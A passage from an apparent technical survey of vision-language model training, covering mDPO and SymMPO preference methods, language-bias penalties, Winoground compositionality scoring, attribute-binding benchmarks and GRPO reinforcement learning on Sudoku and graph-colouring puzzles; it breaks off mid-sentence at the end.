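The image pair combines the same answer with the whole photo and with a random crop, which covers less than 20% of the photo and may show no more than an ear. A model that has learned only the style raises the probability of the sentence about the two dogs for both images. L is then +2 for both, so the difference is zero and this part of the loss stays at 0.69. It falls only if the answer gains more probability with the whole photo than with the crop.

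mDPO includes the anchor because DPO's loss can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable. Wang and colleagues often saw that probability fall during ordinary DPO. The anchor's own loss drops from 0.74 to 0.60 as the preferred answer's log-ratio rises from −1 to +2.

The choice of the worse image greatly affects how often the model invents objects. With the small crop, 27.0% of Bunny's descriptions on Object HalBench contained an invented object, down from 43.0% before training. Crops of 20–50% gave 33.7%. Using a random other image helped little, giving 40.7%, probably because a model can tell an unrelated picture apart without relying on fine details.

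### Results on Bunny and LLaVA-1.5

| Model and training | Hallucination rate (MMHal-Bench) | Descriptions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | Invented objects (CHAIR, AMBER) | Coverage (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 58% | 43.0% | 9.8% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 56% | 44.3% | 7.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 42% | 27.0% | 4.9% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57% | 54.7% | 7.4% | 51.8% |
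| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 65% | 49.0% | 6.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 54% | 35.7% | 4.4% | 52.4% |

On LLaVA-1.5, ordinary DPO raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate, while mDPO cut it by only three percentage points. Bunny improved much more with mDPO. Experts who compared Bunny's answers after the two kinds of training preferred the DPO version in only 11% of cases.

Bunny's coverage also fell by eight points, so some of its improvement probably comes from naming fewer objects, as Lee found for other preference-trained models. That can't explain LLaVA-1.5's improvement, because it covered slightly more objects after training while its CHAIR fell from 7.4% to 4.4%.

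About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on Bunny's MMHal-Bench score comes from the twelve questions with a false premise, such as the one about jam on the empty toast. Bunny scored 0.83 out of 6 on these before preference training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Counting improved from 2.50 with DPO to 3.50 with mDPO, and spatial relations from 2.67 to 3.25. The score on attributes fell slightly, from 3.25 to 3.08, and both are below the 3.92 Bunny scored before preference training. With twelve questions in each category, only the change on false premises is clearly large. It is also the least surprising change, since a model can only reject a false premise by comparing the question with the picture.

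Removing either added term raised Bunny's hallucination rate, from 42% with the full method to 53% without the image pairs and 48% without the anchor.

### An objection to image pairs

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that mDPO's image-pair term doesn't follow from the theory behind DPO. In DPO's derivation, β × log Z cancels because both answers belong to the same image and question. In mDPO's image pair, the photo and the crop each have their own Z, so the two β × log Z terms don't cancel, and the formula leaves out their difference. The image-pair term can still push a model in a useful direction, but it lacks DPO's theoretical justification.

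Liu and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with both mDPO and DPO on the same new data, built from 21,400 pairs of images and requests. mDPO did much better on AMBER's yes/no questions, with 80.6% accuracy against 71.3% for DPO. The hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench were almost equal (50.0% and 49.0%), and on Object HalBench mDPO invented objects in more descriptions (19.9% against 12.9%). They suspect their data caused this last result, because they judged answers against machine-written captions, which miss fine details. The advantage of image pairs seems to depend on the data and the test.

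SymMPO instead pairs each photo with the most similar other photo in the dataset and obtains a good answer for each. For each photo, its own answer is the better one and the other photo's answer is the worse one. Each comparison now involves one image and two answers, so Z cancels.

This arrangement also blocks the shortcut through wording. Suppose a model changes the probabilities of the two answers without regard to the image, so that the difference between their log-ratios is d for the first photo. For the second photo it is −d, and the combined loss is

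− log σ(β × d) − log σ(−β × d)

This is lowest when d is zero, where it equals 1.39, the value before training. Any preference for one style raises it. The full method also includes an ordinary DPO term, which a model can still lower through style. On the same data, SymMPO reached a hallucination rate of 42.7% on MMHal-Bench, but its 19.5% on Object HalBench was hardly better than mDPO's.

### Measuring the gain with and without the image

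The experiment on Bunny compared models after training. Chen and Li looked for the same problem during training. At each point they measured how much more probable a training answer had become, once with the image and once without it:

gain with image = log(P_now(answer | image, question) ÷ P_start(answer | image, question))

text-only gain = log(P_now(answer | question) ÷ P_start(answer | question))

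Chen and Li treat the text-only gain as a measure of language bias. During the instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two curves nearly coincided. During DPO on the RLHF-V pairs, the text-only gain for the preferred answers was the larger one. Freezing the vision encoder in another model, LLaVA-NeXT-3B, hardly changed the text-only curve during instruction tuning, so they attribute the bias to the training objective rather than to the encoder's ability to adapt.

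Their remedy is a penalty on the text-only gain, in a different form for each kind of training:

penalty in instruction tuning = |text-only gain|

penalty in DPO = − log σ(−β × text-only gain)

The first keeps the image-free predictions close to where they started. The second pushes the text-only gain below zero, because instruction tuning has already given the model some language bias before DPO begins. With β at 0.1, the loss is 1.70 for a gain of 15, 0.69 for no gain, and 0.20 for a gain of −15.

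In instruction tuning, the penalty improved LLaVA-1.5-7B on most benchmarks. Accuracy on VizWiz, which uses questions blind people asked about their own photos, rose from 50.1% to 54.0%. Hallucination scores changed less. The share of Object HalBench descriptions with invented objects fell from 54.7% to 52.2%. The difference was clearer when human annotators checked 100 long descriptions and counted 121 errors, down from 155.

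Chen and Li added an anchor like mDPO's to DPO before adding their penalty, so the effects of the anchor and the penalty can be separated. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench after training on the RLHF-V pairs and on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, a collection of answers from twelve VLMs judged by GPT-4V.

| Training | RLHF-V pairs | VLFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66% | 55% |
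| DPO with anchor | 54% | 47% |
| DPO with anchor and penalty | 43% | 46% |

On the RLHF-V pairs, the anchor and the penalty helped about equally. On VLFeedback, nearly all of the improvement came from the anchor, which doesn't target language bias. The penalty's small effect there suggests that neglect of the image isn't the main fault in every preference dataset.

The penalty seems to matter most in long answers. When Chen and Li varied the length of descriptions on AMBER, the share containing a hallucination was similar for short descriptions, but at 128 tokens it was 24.6% with DPO and 19.4% with the penalty.

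The newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed less of the problem. During DPO, the gap between its gain with the image and its text-only gain was wider than LLaVA-1.5's, which Chen and Li interpret as weaker reliance on text. The penalty also helped it less. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 44% to 49% with DPO, but only to 46% with the penalty.

### Blind visual instruction tuning

If much of what a model learns from these data comes from the text, it should be able to learn that part without images. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, using two VLMs built on 7-billion-parameter language models. Before the usual instruction tuning, they added a "blind" phase in which the models trained on the questions and answers without the images.

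The blind phase raised the average over 16 image benchmarks from 37.3 to 38.2 for one model and from 38.6 to 39.6 for the other. Han and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may learn the task format first, leaving the second phase for learning to use the images. They may also get better at answering questions that don't really need the image.

The separate scores suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. Scores on science, mathematics and other knowledge questions rose most, by about two points for each model, while scores for reading text and charts fell by 0.7 and 1.0. A better grasp of the format should have helped with charts too, but background knowledge is little use for reading a number off a bar. Spatial and counting tasks improved by 0.7 for both models, which fits the first explanation better. Some of the gain may also come from the additional training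 that the blind phase provides.

Han and colleagues advise against making the blind phase standard practice, because a model should detect when an image is missing. They asked a range of 2025 chatbots two multiple-choice questions about "the image" without attaching one. GPT-5 in thinking mode picked "a person's arm", and Claude Opus 4.1 described an urban street with trees. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that there was no image. Two questions that ask for a direct choice are only anecdotal evidence, but they show that answering without an image wasn't limited to small open models.

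### What a matching text-only gain proves

Chen and Li conclude from their curves that training improves the model's text predictions at the expense of its use of the image. Some algebra shows that coinciding curves prove less than this. Call the difference between an answer's log-probability with the image and without it the image's contribution. Rearranging the two definitions gives

gain with image − text-only gain = contribution now − contribution at the start

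When training raises an answer's log-probability equally with and without the image, the image contributes as much as it did before training, which may be a lot. For example, if the log-probability rises from −40 to −25 with the image and from −46 to −31 without it, both gains are 15, and the image makes the answer about 400 times (e^6) as probable both before and after training.

The strongest argument for the harmless reading is that most words in an answer can be predicted without the image. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, measured how much the image contributed to single words in LLaVA-1.5's training answers, using a blurred image for comparison. The contribution was 0.03 for an instance of "a" and 0.01 for "of", but 5.7 for "flying" and 6.1 for "black". When a long answer has only a few words like "flying" and "black", learning the style will dominate both curves,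 whether or not the model also reads the colours correctly.

Even the visual words can become predictable without the image partway through an answer. The text-only measurement still includes the answer's earlier words, such as "two dogs, both lying", and whoever wrote them had information about the picture. *BTS* (Shin, 2026) suggests that the same happens in captions, where the image-free prediction builds on words the model wrote while it had the image.

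If training raises an answer's log-probability more without the image than with it, as in DPO, the image's contribution has shrunk. But this can happen to a model that uses the image well. Suppose the model gives "two" a probability of 90% with the photo and 50% without it. Training can add little to the 90%, and a rise to 95% is a log-probability gain of 0.05. A rise from 50% to 60% without the photo is a gain of 0.18. The image's contribution falls even though the model's answer with the image has improved.

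The stronger evidence that preference training can neglect the image comes from experiments that changed the training. Bunny did no worse when the images were removed from its preference pairs. In the annotators' count from the last section, adding the penalty to DPO removed over a third of the errors. If the text-only gain were just harmless predictability, suppressing it shouldn't have helped, although a penalty can also help just by limiting how far training moves the model. The problem also doesn't seem to come only from machine-written answers. After Chen and Li added 160,000 human-written captions to the instruction data, their penalty still lowered the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 52% to 48%.

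Both readings can be partly right, because predictable words can outweigh the visual ones in training. Lee and Hwang trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 70% of image examples where the picture contributed most, and computed the loss only on words above the same threshold. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 71% to 63%. Training on a random 70% of the examples gave 74%, so the improvement didn't come from using less data. The 13-billion-parameter version improved from 67% to 63% with only a fifth of the original answer tokens in the loss. The answers were largely predictable, and training on the predictable parts had apparently made the models somewhat worse.

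Shin's experiments from November 2026 show why the image's contribution is still a poor target for training, although it works fairly well as a diagnostic. On POPE, the image contributed less to a randomly chosen wrong answer from LLaVA-1.5-7B than to a randomly chosen right one about 80% of the time. Shin then used DPO to make the model prefer reference answers to the answers it gave without the image. The contribution for a typical POPE answer rose from about 0.6 to 12.3, which means the image made the chosen answer over 200,000 times as probable, up from about twice. But accuracy fell from 88.2% to 87.0% in the random setting and from 86.3% to 84.9% in the popular one, mainly because the model missed more objects that were there.

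This run was small, with 2,347 pairs and no yes/no questions, but it shows that a model can widen the gap without getting better at interpreting images, for instance by making worse predictions when the image is absent. The same shortcut is possible with mDPO's image pairs, where a model can lower the loss by doing worse on the crop, and with Chen and Li's penalty. SymMPO's symmetric pairs make the shortcut harder, because both images are intact photos and the model has to favour the right answer for each.

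## Winoground: telling apart captions that use the same words

SymMPO trains on two photos and two answers at a time, so that wording alone can't separate the good answers from the bad ones. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same arrangement as a test. It contains 400 sets of two images and two captions, and both captions in a set use the same words in a different order. In one set, the captions are "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model that detects a mug and some grass, but not which is inside the other, can't match the captions to the photos.

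### Text, image and group scores

The model under test rates how well each caption fits each image. CLIP does this by comparing its vector for the image with its vector for the caption. For a VLM that writes text, researchers usually ask whether the image shows the caption and take the probability of "yes". Suppose a model gives these ratings to the mug set:

| | Photo of a mug in grass | Photo of grass in a mug |
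|---|---|---|
| "a mug in some grass" | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| "some grass in a mug" | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The text score measures whether the model matches each photo to its own caption. The model passes because it rates the correct caption higher for both the first photo (0.30 against 0.28) and the second (0.35 against 0.33). The image score measures whether the model matches each caption to its own photo. The model fails because it rates "a mug in some grass" higher with the wrong photo (0.33 against 0.30). The group score requires passing both, so the model fails that too. Each reported score is the percentage of the 400 sets that the model passes.

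Random ratings would pass the text and image scores 25% of the time each, because each score requires two correct comparisons. For the group score, the two correct image-caption combinations must have the two highest ratings of the four. Only one of the six possible top pairs meets this condition, so chance is 1/6, or 16.7%.

A model that ignores either the image or the word order gets a group score of zero, because ties count as failures. It rates a caption the same with both photos if it ignores the image, and rates both captions the same with any photo if it ignores word order.

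### The first results

None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested in 2022 beat chance on the group score. These models predate instruction-tuned VLMs.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| VinVL (best group score) | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

A model can score below chance without getting the captions backwards. In the mug example, the second photo gets the higher rating with both captions, perhaps because it is a clearer picture. A model that rates the photos this way fails the image score regardless of how it handles word order. Most of the models had a group score of 0% when both images came from the same photo series.

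Some of the sets are also poor tests of compositionality. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, examined all 400 and found only 171 that test it directly. Others depend on an idiom such as "fishing for compliments", an odd photo or outside knowledge, and in 38 sets the object that matters is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see. But these added difficulties don't fully explain the failure. CLIP beat chance on all three scores only for sets in which the swap creates an idiom or changes a word's sense, and those sets don't require compositional reasoning.

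### Why CLIP can ignore word order

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, argue that training CLIP to pick a photo's caption out of a batch does little to teach it word order. If a photo shows a horse eating grass and the other captions in the batch are about kitchens and buses, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to identify the right caption.

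The loss for one photo is

loss = − log P(right caption, out of all captions in the batch)

A model that ignores word order can bring this loss close to zero. If the batch also contains "the grass is eating the horse", the same model has to give both captions equal probability, at most 1/2 each, so its loss can't fall below log 2, or 0.69. Word order matters only when the batch contains such a contrast, and captions scraped from the web rarely supply one. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the argument to the word "not". Few people caption a photo "a dog not on the grass", so CLIP typically gives that phrase almost the same vector as "a dog on the grass", and larger versions of CLIP have the same problem.

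To test their explanation, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions in COCO and Flickr30k. Most models still matched captions to photos nearly as well as before, so the usual tests had not required them to use word order either.

The ARO benchmark (Attribution, Relation and Order) has more than 50,000 test cases. Its relation and attribute questions show one image with two captions, so guessing scores 50%. CLIP scored 62% on attributes, such as whether the cat is crouched and the door is open, or the reverse. It scored 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. BLIP, another early model, scored 88% on attributes but gave the caption "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

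The obvious remedy is to add the missing contrasts to the training batches. Yuksekgonul and colleagues added reordered captions and very similar photos, known as hard negatives, and CLIP improved considerably on ARO. Further training with the usual loss doesn't have this effect. In *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, Li, Huang and Tian (2026) trained CLIP this way on COCO, and its accuracy on ARO's word-order questions fell from 54.1% to 49.1%, where chance is 20%. They then hid the words for relations and attributes and trained the model to recover them from the image. They also hid the matching parts of the image and trained it to recover those from the text. Accuracy rose to 76.0% without hard negatives, but on What's-up, a test of spatial relations, accuracy barely changed (41.8% to 43.2%, where chance is 41.7%).

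### Passing the test without the image

A model can reject a caption like "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the image, because the sentence is implausible. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this weakness in all the benchmarks they examined in which a model picks the right caption for an image. Models that never received the image outperformed the best vision-language models. A model trained on hard negatives can therefore improve on such a benchmark by learning which sentences sound wrong.

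SugarCrepe is a replacement benchmark in which a language model writes fluent, sensible wrong captions, and a filtering step removes cases that can be solved from the text alone. Tests on SugarCrepe showed that the improvements from earlier remedies had been greatly overestimated. But the masking method of Li, Huang and Tian still raised CLIP's accuracy on the benchmark's relation questions from 68.8% to 77.1%.

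Careful wording may not be enough. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2025), in *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, cite later studies that found language biases even in well-formed captions, and recommend using two images as well as two captions. The objection doesn't apply to Winoground, which already does this. Each caption matches one of the photos, so a model that always picks the more natural sentence gets one photo wrong.

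### What the encoder passes on

CLIP's image encoder has a fault related to its indifference to word order. This fault can affect a VLM, which uses CLIP only for images and reads the question with a language model. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collects "CLIP-blind" pairs, images that look clearly different to people but get nearly the same vector from CLIP. Its benchmark, MMVP, has 150 such pairs with simple questions about the difference, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images.

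If the encoder discards which way the dog is facing, training the language model cannot recover it. This explanation is plausible for LLaVA because its encoder stayed frozen throughout training. But CLIP's comparisons use a single vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA uses one for each square of the grid, and these may contain details that the single vector loses.

Two results suggest that they do. *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) reports a Winoground group score of 7.3% for the CLIP model closest to the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports 27.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A language model can evidently get more out of this type of encoder than CLIP does by comparing image and caption embeddings.

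Miranda and colleagues found something similar without using a language model. They cut images into overlapping crops, split captions into phrases such as "black cat", and matched each phrase to its best-fitting crop. On computer-generated scenes with swapped colours, this raised the group score of SigLIP 2, a newer encoder of the same type, from 4.8% to 95.3%. The encoder could already recognize the colours, but its single vector did not reliably keep them attached to the right objects. With swapped sizes, the score rose only from 4.4% to 17.2%. The method enlarges all crops to the same dimensions, which removes much of the information about size.

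Text encoders also seem to capture information that the models don't use when matching captions to images. Diwan and colleagues reworded the Winoground captions so that the two in each set were easy to tell apart from their text vectors, but the models still couldn't match them to the images. They suspect that the main problem is in combining text and image information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) later reached the same conclusion.

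### Scores of instruction-tuned models

VLMs built on large language models do much better than the models of 2022.

| Model | Winoground group score |
|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.5% |
| Molmo-7B | 49.5% |
| GPT-4V with special prompting | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% |
| Crowdworkers | 85.5% |

The GPT figures come from *Test-Time Matching* by Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), and the other models' scores come from Bhattacharya's comparison. The comparison is rough because Bhattacharya describes Qwen3-VL's ratings in one place as a similarity between vectors and in another as the probability of "yes". The table also can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of better encoders, stronger language models and more data.

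GPT-4.1 has the highest score here, but it dates from April 2025, and newer models may well do better. The standard method is hard to apply to some of them because it requires the probability that the model assigns to "yes". Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 didn't provide these probabilities at the time.

Bhattacharya also tried to improve the models' scores by extracting relations from the captions, such as "dog, chasing, cat". Qwen3-VL first picked out the relations it detected in the image and then judged the caption using only those, which raised its group score to 66.0%. LLaVA-1.5-7B received the relations in its prompt, and its score fell from 27.5% to 20.3%.

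### Does the scoring understate ability?

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score is unnecessarily strict. They propose comparing the two possible ways of matching the whole set:

joint match = 1 if (sum of the two correct ratings) > (sum of the two swapped ratings)

The model in the mug example failed the group score but passes the joint match, because the correct ratings add up to 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 and the swapped ones to 0.33 + 0.28 = 0.61. Under the joint match, GPT-4.1's result rises from 69.8% to 91.4%, and the result for SigLIP-B16, a small encoder, rises from 10.3% to 67.0%.

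Much of this increase comes from an easier test. There are only two possible matchings, so chance is 50%. One way to adjust for this is to measure how far a score has moved from chance towards 100%. By this measure, SigLIP's 67.0% is only about a third of the way. GPT-4.1 goes from 64% of the way under the old score to 83% under the new one, a real but smaller improvement.

Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's result as the first to surpass human performance on Winoground. But the human figure of 85.5% comes from the stricter score, and it too is 83% of the way from chance to a perfect score. The crowdworkers also saw only one image and one caption at a time. Thrush and colleagues expected people to do substantially better if they could see the whole set, which the joint match in effect lets the model do.

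Zhu and colleagues can answer the objection that they switched tests by training the model on the matching it chose, after which it will pass under the original group score whenever that choice was right. Training on the most confident choices first and gradually adding the rest brings SigLIP-B16 to 72.5% without any labels. The method relies on the information that each caption belongs to exactly one of two images, which a user who uploads a single photo doesn't provide.

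Anudeep and Poddar found that of the 355 sets on which a small CLIP model failed the image score, 213 (60%) had the right joint match and so pass under the new score. In these sets, as in the mug example, one photo had higher ratings with both captions. They removed this offset by subtracting from each image's vector the part that it shares with the average of the two captions. CLIP's group score rose from 9% to 31%, equal to its text score, and they prove that no correction of this kind can raise it further. In the remaining 69% of sets, CLIP still rated the wrong caption higher for at least one photo, so strict scoring explains why CLIP was below chance but not why it was so far below people.

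### LLaVA and the first image

In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether fine-tuning teaches this skill. They turned each Winoground set into four choices, two between images and two between captions. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200 of the sets, with written explanations of the right answers, and tested the models on the other 200. The table shows accuracy when the models explained each choice before making it. Guessing gives 50%.

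| Choice | LLaVA-1.5 before | LLaVA-1.5 after | Qwen2.5-VL before | Qwen2.5-VL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First caption: which image? | 94.7% | 51.5% | 71.5% | 66.5% |
| Second caption: which image? | 0.8% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| First image: which caption? | 44.5% | 77.0% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| Second image: which caption? | 8.5% | 36.0% | 74.0% | 65.0% |

Before training, LLaVA picked the first image almost every time, which was right for the first caption and wrong for the second. Training removed this bias and made its accuracy similar for both captions, but the average only rose from 48% to 51%. Qwen2.5-VL's average over all four choices fell from 71% to 68%.

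Liang and colleagues think 200 sets were probably too few, so the experiment doesn't rule out that more data would help. The format may also have been part of LLaVA's problem, because the model had been trained on one image at a time. With one image and one caption, the same model's group score is above chance.

Qwen2.5-VL's results also depended on the format. Before training, its accuracy on the first caption was 71.5% when it explained before answering but 42.5% when it answered first. A small difference between two models' Winoground scores may therefore reflect the prompt more than the models.

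### Colours that belong to the object next door

Newer models still attach properties to the wrong object, although less often. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this error with 9,580 questions about 524 images containing groups of three to six objects of the same kind. For a row of cars in different colours, a model might have to give the colour of the leftmost car or the position of the red one. An answer counts as a misbinding if it gives the colour or position of another car in the group.

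| Model | Correct | Misbinding | Answer matches no object in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 9.7% |

Nearly all of the progress on this test since LLaVA-1.5 has come from fewer misbindings, while the share of answers that match nothing in the group has hardly changed. The usual hallucination measures, CHAIR and POPE, would miss both the misbindings and the improvement because they check whether objects are present. A description that gives the blue car's colour to the red car still names only objects that are there.

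About 80% of the misbindings took the answer from a neighbouring object, compared with the roughly 60% expected if models picked one of the other objects at random. The expected rate is high because most of the groups have only three members. The excess suggests that nearby objects compete with each other.

### Does preference training help?

There is little direct evidence on whether preference training helps models on Winoground. Most preference data weren't designed to teach this skill, and relation reasoning barely improved in the LLaVA-RLHF experiments. Position errors made up a fifth of the corrections for RLHF-V, but correcting one description differs from telling two similar scenes apart.

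In *SCRAMBLe* (2025), a language model writes captions that are close to the correct one but combine its parts wrongly, and the VLM learns through DPO to prefer the correct caption. Molmo-7B's group score on Winoground rose from 49.5% to 54.8%, or about 21 more sets out of 400. This before-and-after comparison can't show whether training the model to imitate the correct captions would have worked as well as preference training.

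Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *VAPR*. They took 30,000 good answers from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and had GPT-4o introduce one kind of error into each, such as a wrong attribute, count or spatial relation. For example, it changed "four" to "six" in "There are four planes visible in the image." The good and bad answers differ in length by only three tokens on average, compared with 15 in RLAIF-V's data, so the model can learn much less from differences in style.

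One copy of each model was trained on the pairs with DPO, and another was trained to imitate the good answers. NaturalBench uses paired questions about paired images, so a model that always answers yes scores badly. CV-Bench tests counting and spatial relations.

| Model | NaturalBench: before | Imitation | DPO | CV-Bench: before | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.7 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 62.1 | 59.5 | 62.9 |
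| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 14.9 | 13.7 | 18.2 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.8 | 23.7 | 32.5 | 75.7 | 67.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.0 | 23.8 | 32.8 | 80.1 | 69.4 | 81.1 |

DPO improved every model on both tests, while imitation made every model worse. Both copies of each model saw the same good answers, so the benefit must come from the contrast with the wrong ones. Imitation may be an unusually weak baseline here. Wadhawan and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the small dataset, and LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on that dataset's source.

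The improvements are also small, and the newest model gained least on NaturalBench. Replacing LLaVA-1.5-7B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B raises the score on that benchmark by 19 points, about ten times as much as training LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO. Some of DPO's effect may be unrelated to compositionality, because the trained models answered yes less often, and a better balance of yes and no answers can by itself raise scores on paired questions.

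Preference training against object hallucination doesn't seem to transfer to other visual benchmarks. Wadhawan and colleagues tested the released RLAIF-V version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which hallucinates far fewer objects than the original. The RLAIF-V version scored 12.9 on NaturalBench, compared with 12.7 for the original, and 59.8 on CV-Bench, compared with 62.1.

A model trained on VaPR's pairs could also learn the shortcut that Hsieh and colleagues found in benchmarks, judging answers by their text alone. GPT-4o edited the answers without seeing the images, and some edits may be less plausible than the originals. In one pair, a man stands "next to" a baby elephant in the good answer and "far away" from it in the bad one. A model might guess from the text that people in photos with baby elephants usually stand close. Training on the same pairs without the images, as Wang and colleagues did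 with Bunny, would show how much of the improvement depends on the images.

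## Sudoku and FrozenLake: what reinforcement learning changes in seeing and in reasoning

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers was only a small part of LLaVA-RLHF's training, but in 2025 it became the standard way to train VLMs to reason about maths problems, charts and puzzles. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had shown with its text model R1 that rewarding correct final answers could teach a model to reason at length, and VLM developers adapted the method.

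A fixed rule is harder to exploit than a reward model, because the model being trained gets no reward for invented detail when its final answer is wrong. But the rule checks only that answer, so the model can misread a chart and still get the full reward if its answer happens to be right, or read the chart perfectly and get none because of an arithmetic error.

### GRPO: marking answers against each other

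The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Unlike PPO, it has no value model. The policy answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward replaces the value model's estimate:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model attempts a photographed Sudoku eight times and solves it twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If the model had solved the puzzle every time or never, all the advantages would be zero and it would learn nothing from those eight attempts.

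The policy then maximizes

average of min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ) × advantage) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, and clip(ρ) keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a correct answer has become 20% more probable, which keeps each update small. The KL penalty works as it did for LLaVA-RLHF.

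Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Suppose one of the six failed attempts read all the digits correctly but then made a mistake in the deduction. It gets −0.58 like the others, so training makes its correct reading less probable along with its faulty reasoning. Over many groups, this penalty on correct reading partly cancels out because successful attempts usually contain correct readings too. It cancels out more fully when the reward correlates more closely with correct reading.

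### Separate scores for reading and solving

In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this with puzzles. With real photos, it is often hard to tell whether a model misread the image or reasoned badly, so they generated images from existing text puzzles. One task is Sudoku with handwritten digits. The other is graph colouring, in which the model must colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two connected points match. The model first writes out the grid or the list of connections, then solves the puzzle.

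The model's perception counts as correct only if its transcription matches the puzzle exactly. The reasoning test replaces that transcription with the correct one and checks whether the model can solve the puzzle from there, so misread digits don't affect the reasoning score.

The two models tested, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, each have 2 billion parameters and scored close to zero on both perception and reasoning at the start. Instruction tuning on 2,000 Sudoku examples raised Qwen3-VL's reasoning score by 43.6 points but its perception score by only 9.8. InternVL3.5 gained 44.8 points in reasoning and 0.2 in perception.

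In the training examples, the transcription makes up just 2.2% of the tokens for graph colouring and 2.5% for Sudoku. The rest is long working by a text model. Because the ordinary loss averages over all tokens, the transcription contributed only 1.3% of Qwen3-VL's loss on graph colouring. Wu and colleagues therefore averaged the two parts separately:

loss = λ × average loss on the transcription + (1 − λ) × average loss on the solution

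With λ at 0.2, a transcription token in graph colouring counts about eleven times as much as a solution token. The researchers also tried NGDiff, which adjusts the weights at every step so that transcription and solution influence the update equally. The table shows the share of puzzles solved from the image.

| Instruction tuning | Graph colouring, Qwen3-VL | Graph colouring, InternVL3.5 | Sudoku, Qwen3-VL | Sudoku, InternVL3.5 |
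|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 9.8% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Best fixed λ | 21.0% | 20.6% | 18.4% | 14.6% |
| NGDiff | 25.0% | 20.6% | 22.0% | 19.0% |

A higher λ improved perception but slowed the learning of reasoning, so an intermediate value worked best. The same trade-off appeared when the models had first trained on transcription alone.

### Why the reward favours reasoning

Reinforcement learning also improved reasoning more than perception, but the number of tokens wasn't the cause here. Wu and colleagues trained the models with GRPO on 16,000 puzzles per task and rewarded only correct solutions. When they gave the transcription half the weight, Qwen3-VL's perception score on graph colouring ended at 2.2%, compared with 22.6% under ordinary GRPO. Extra weight on the transcription helps only if the advantage depends on the transcription's quality.

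In 2,500 sampled attempts per setting, the reward correlated only weakly with correct perception (0.34 to 0.43) but more strongly with correct reasoning (0.65 to 1.00). The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because some perception errors also counted as reasoning errors. Reasoning counted as correct if the solution fitted the model's own transcription, and a misread digit often leaves a Sudoku with no valid solution.

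The remedy is to reward the transcription as well:

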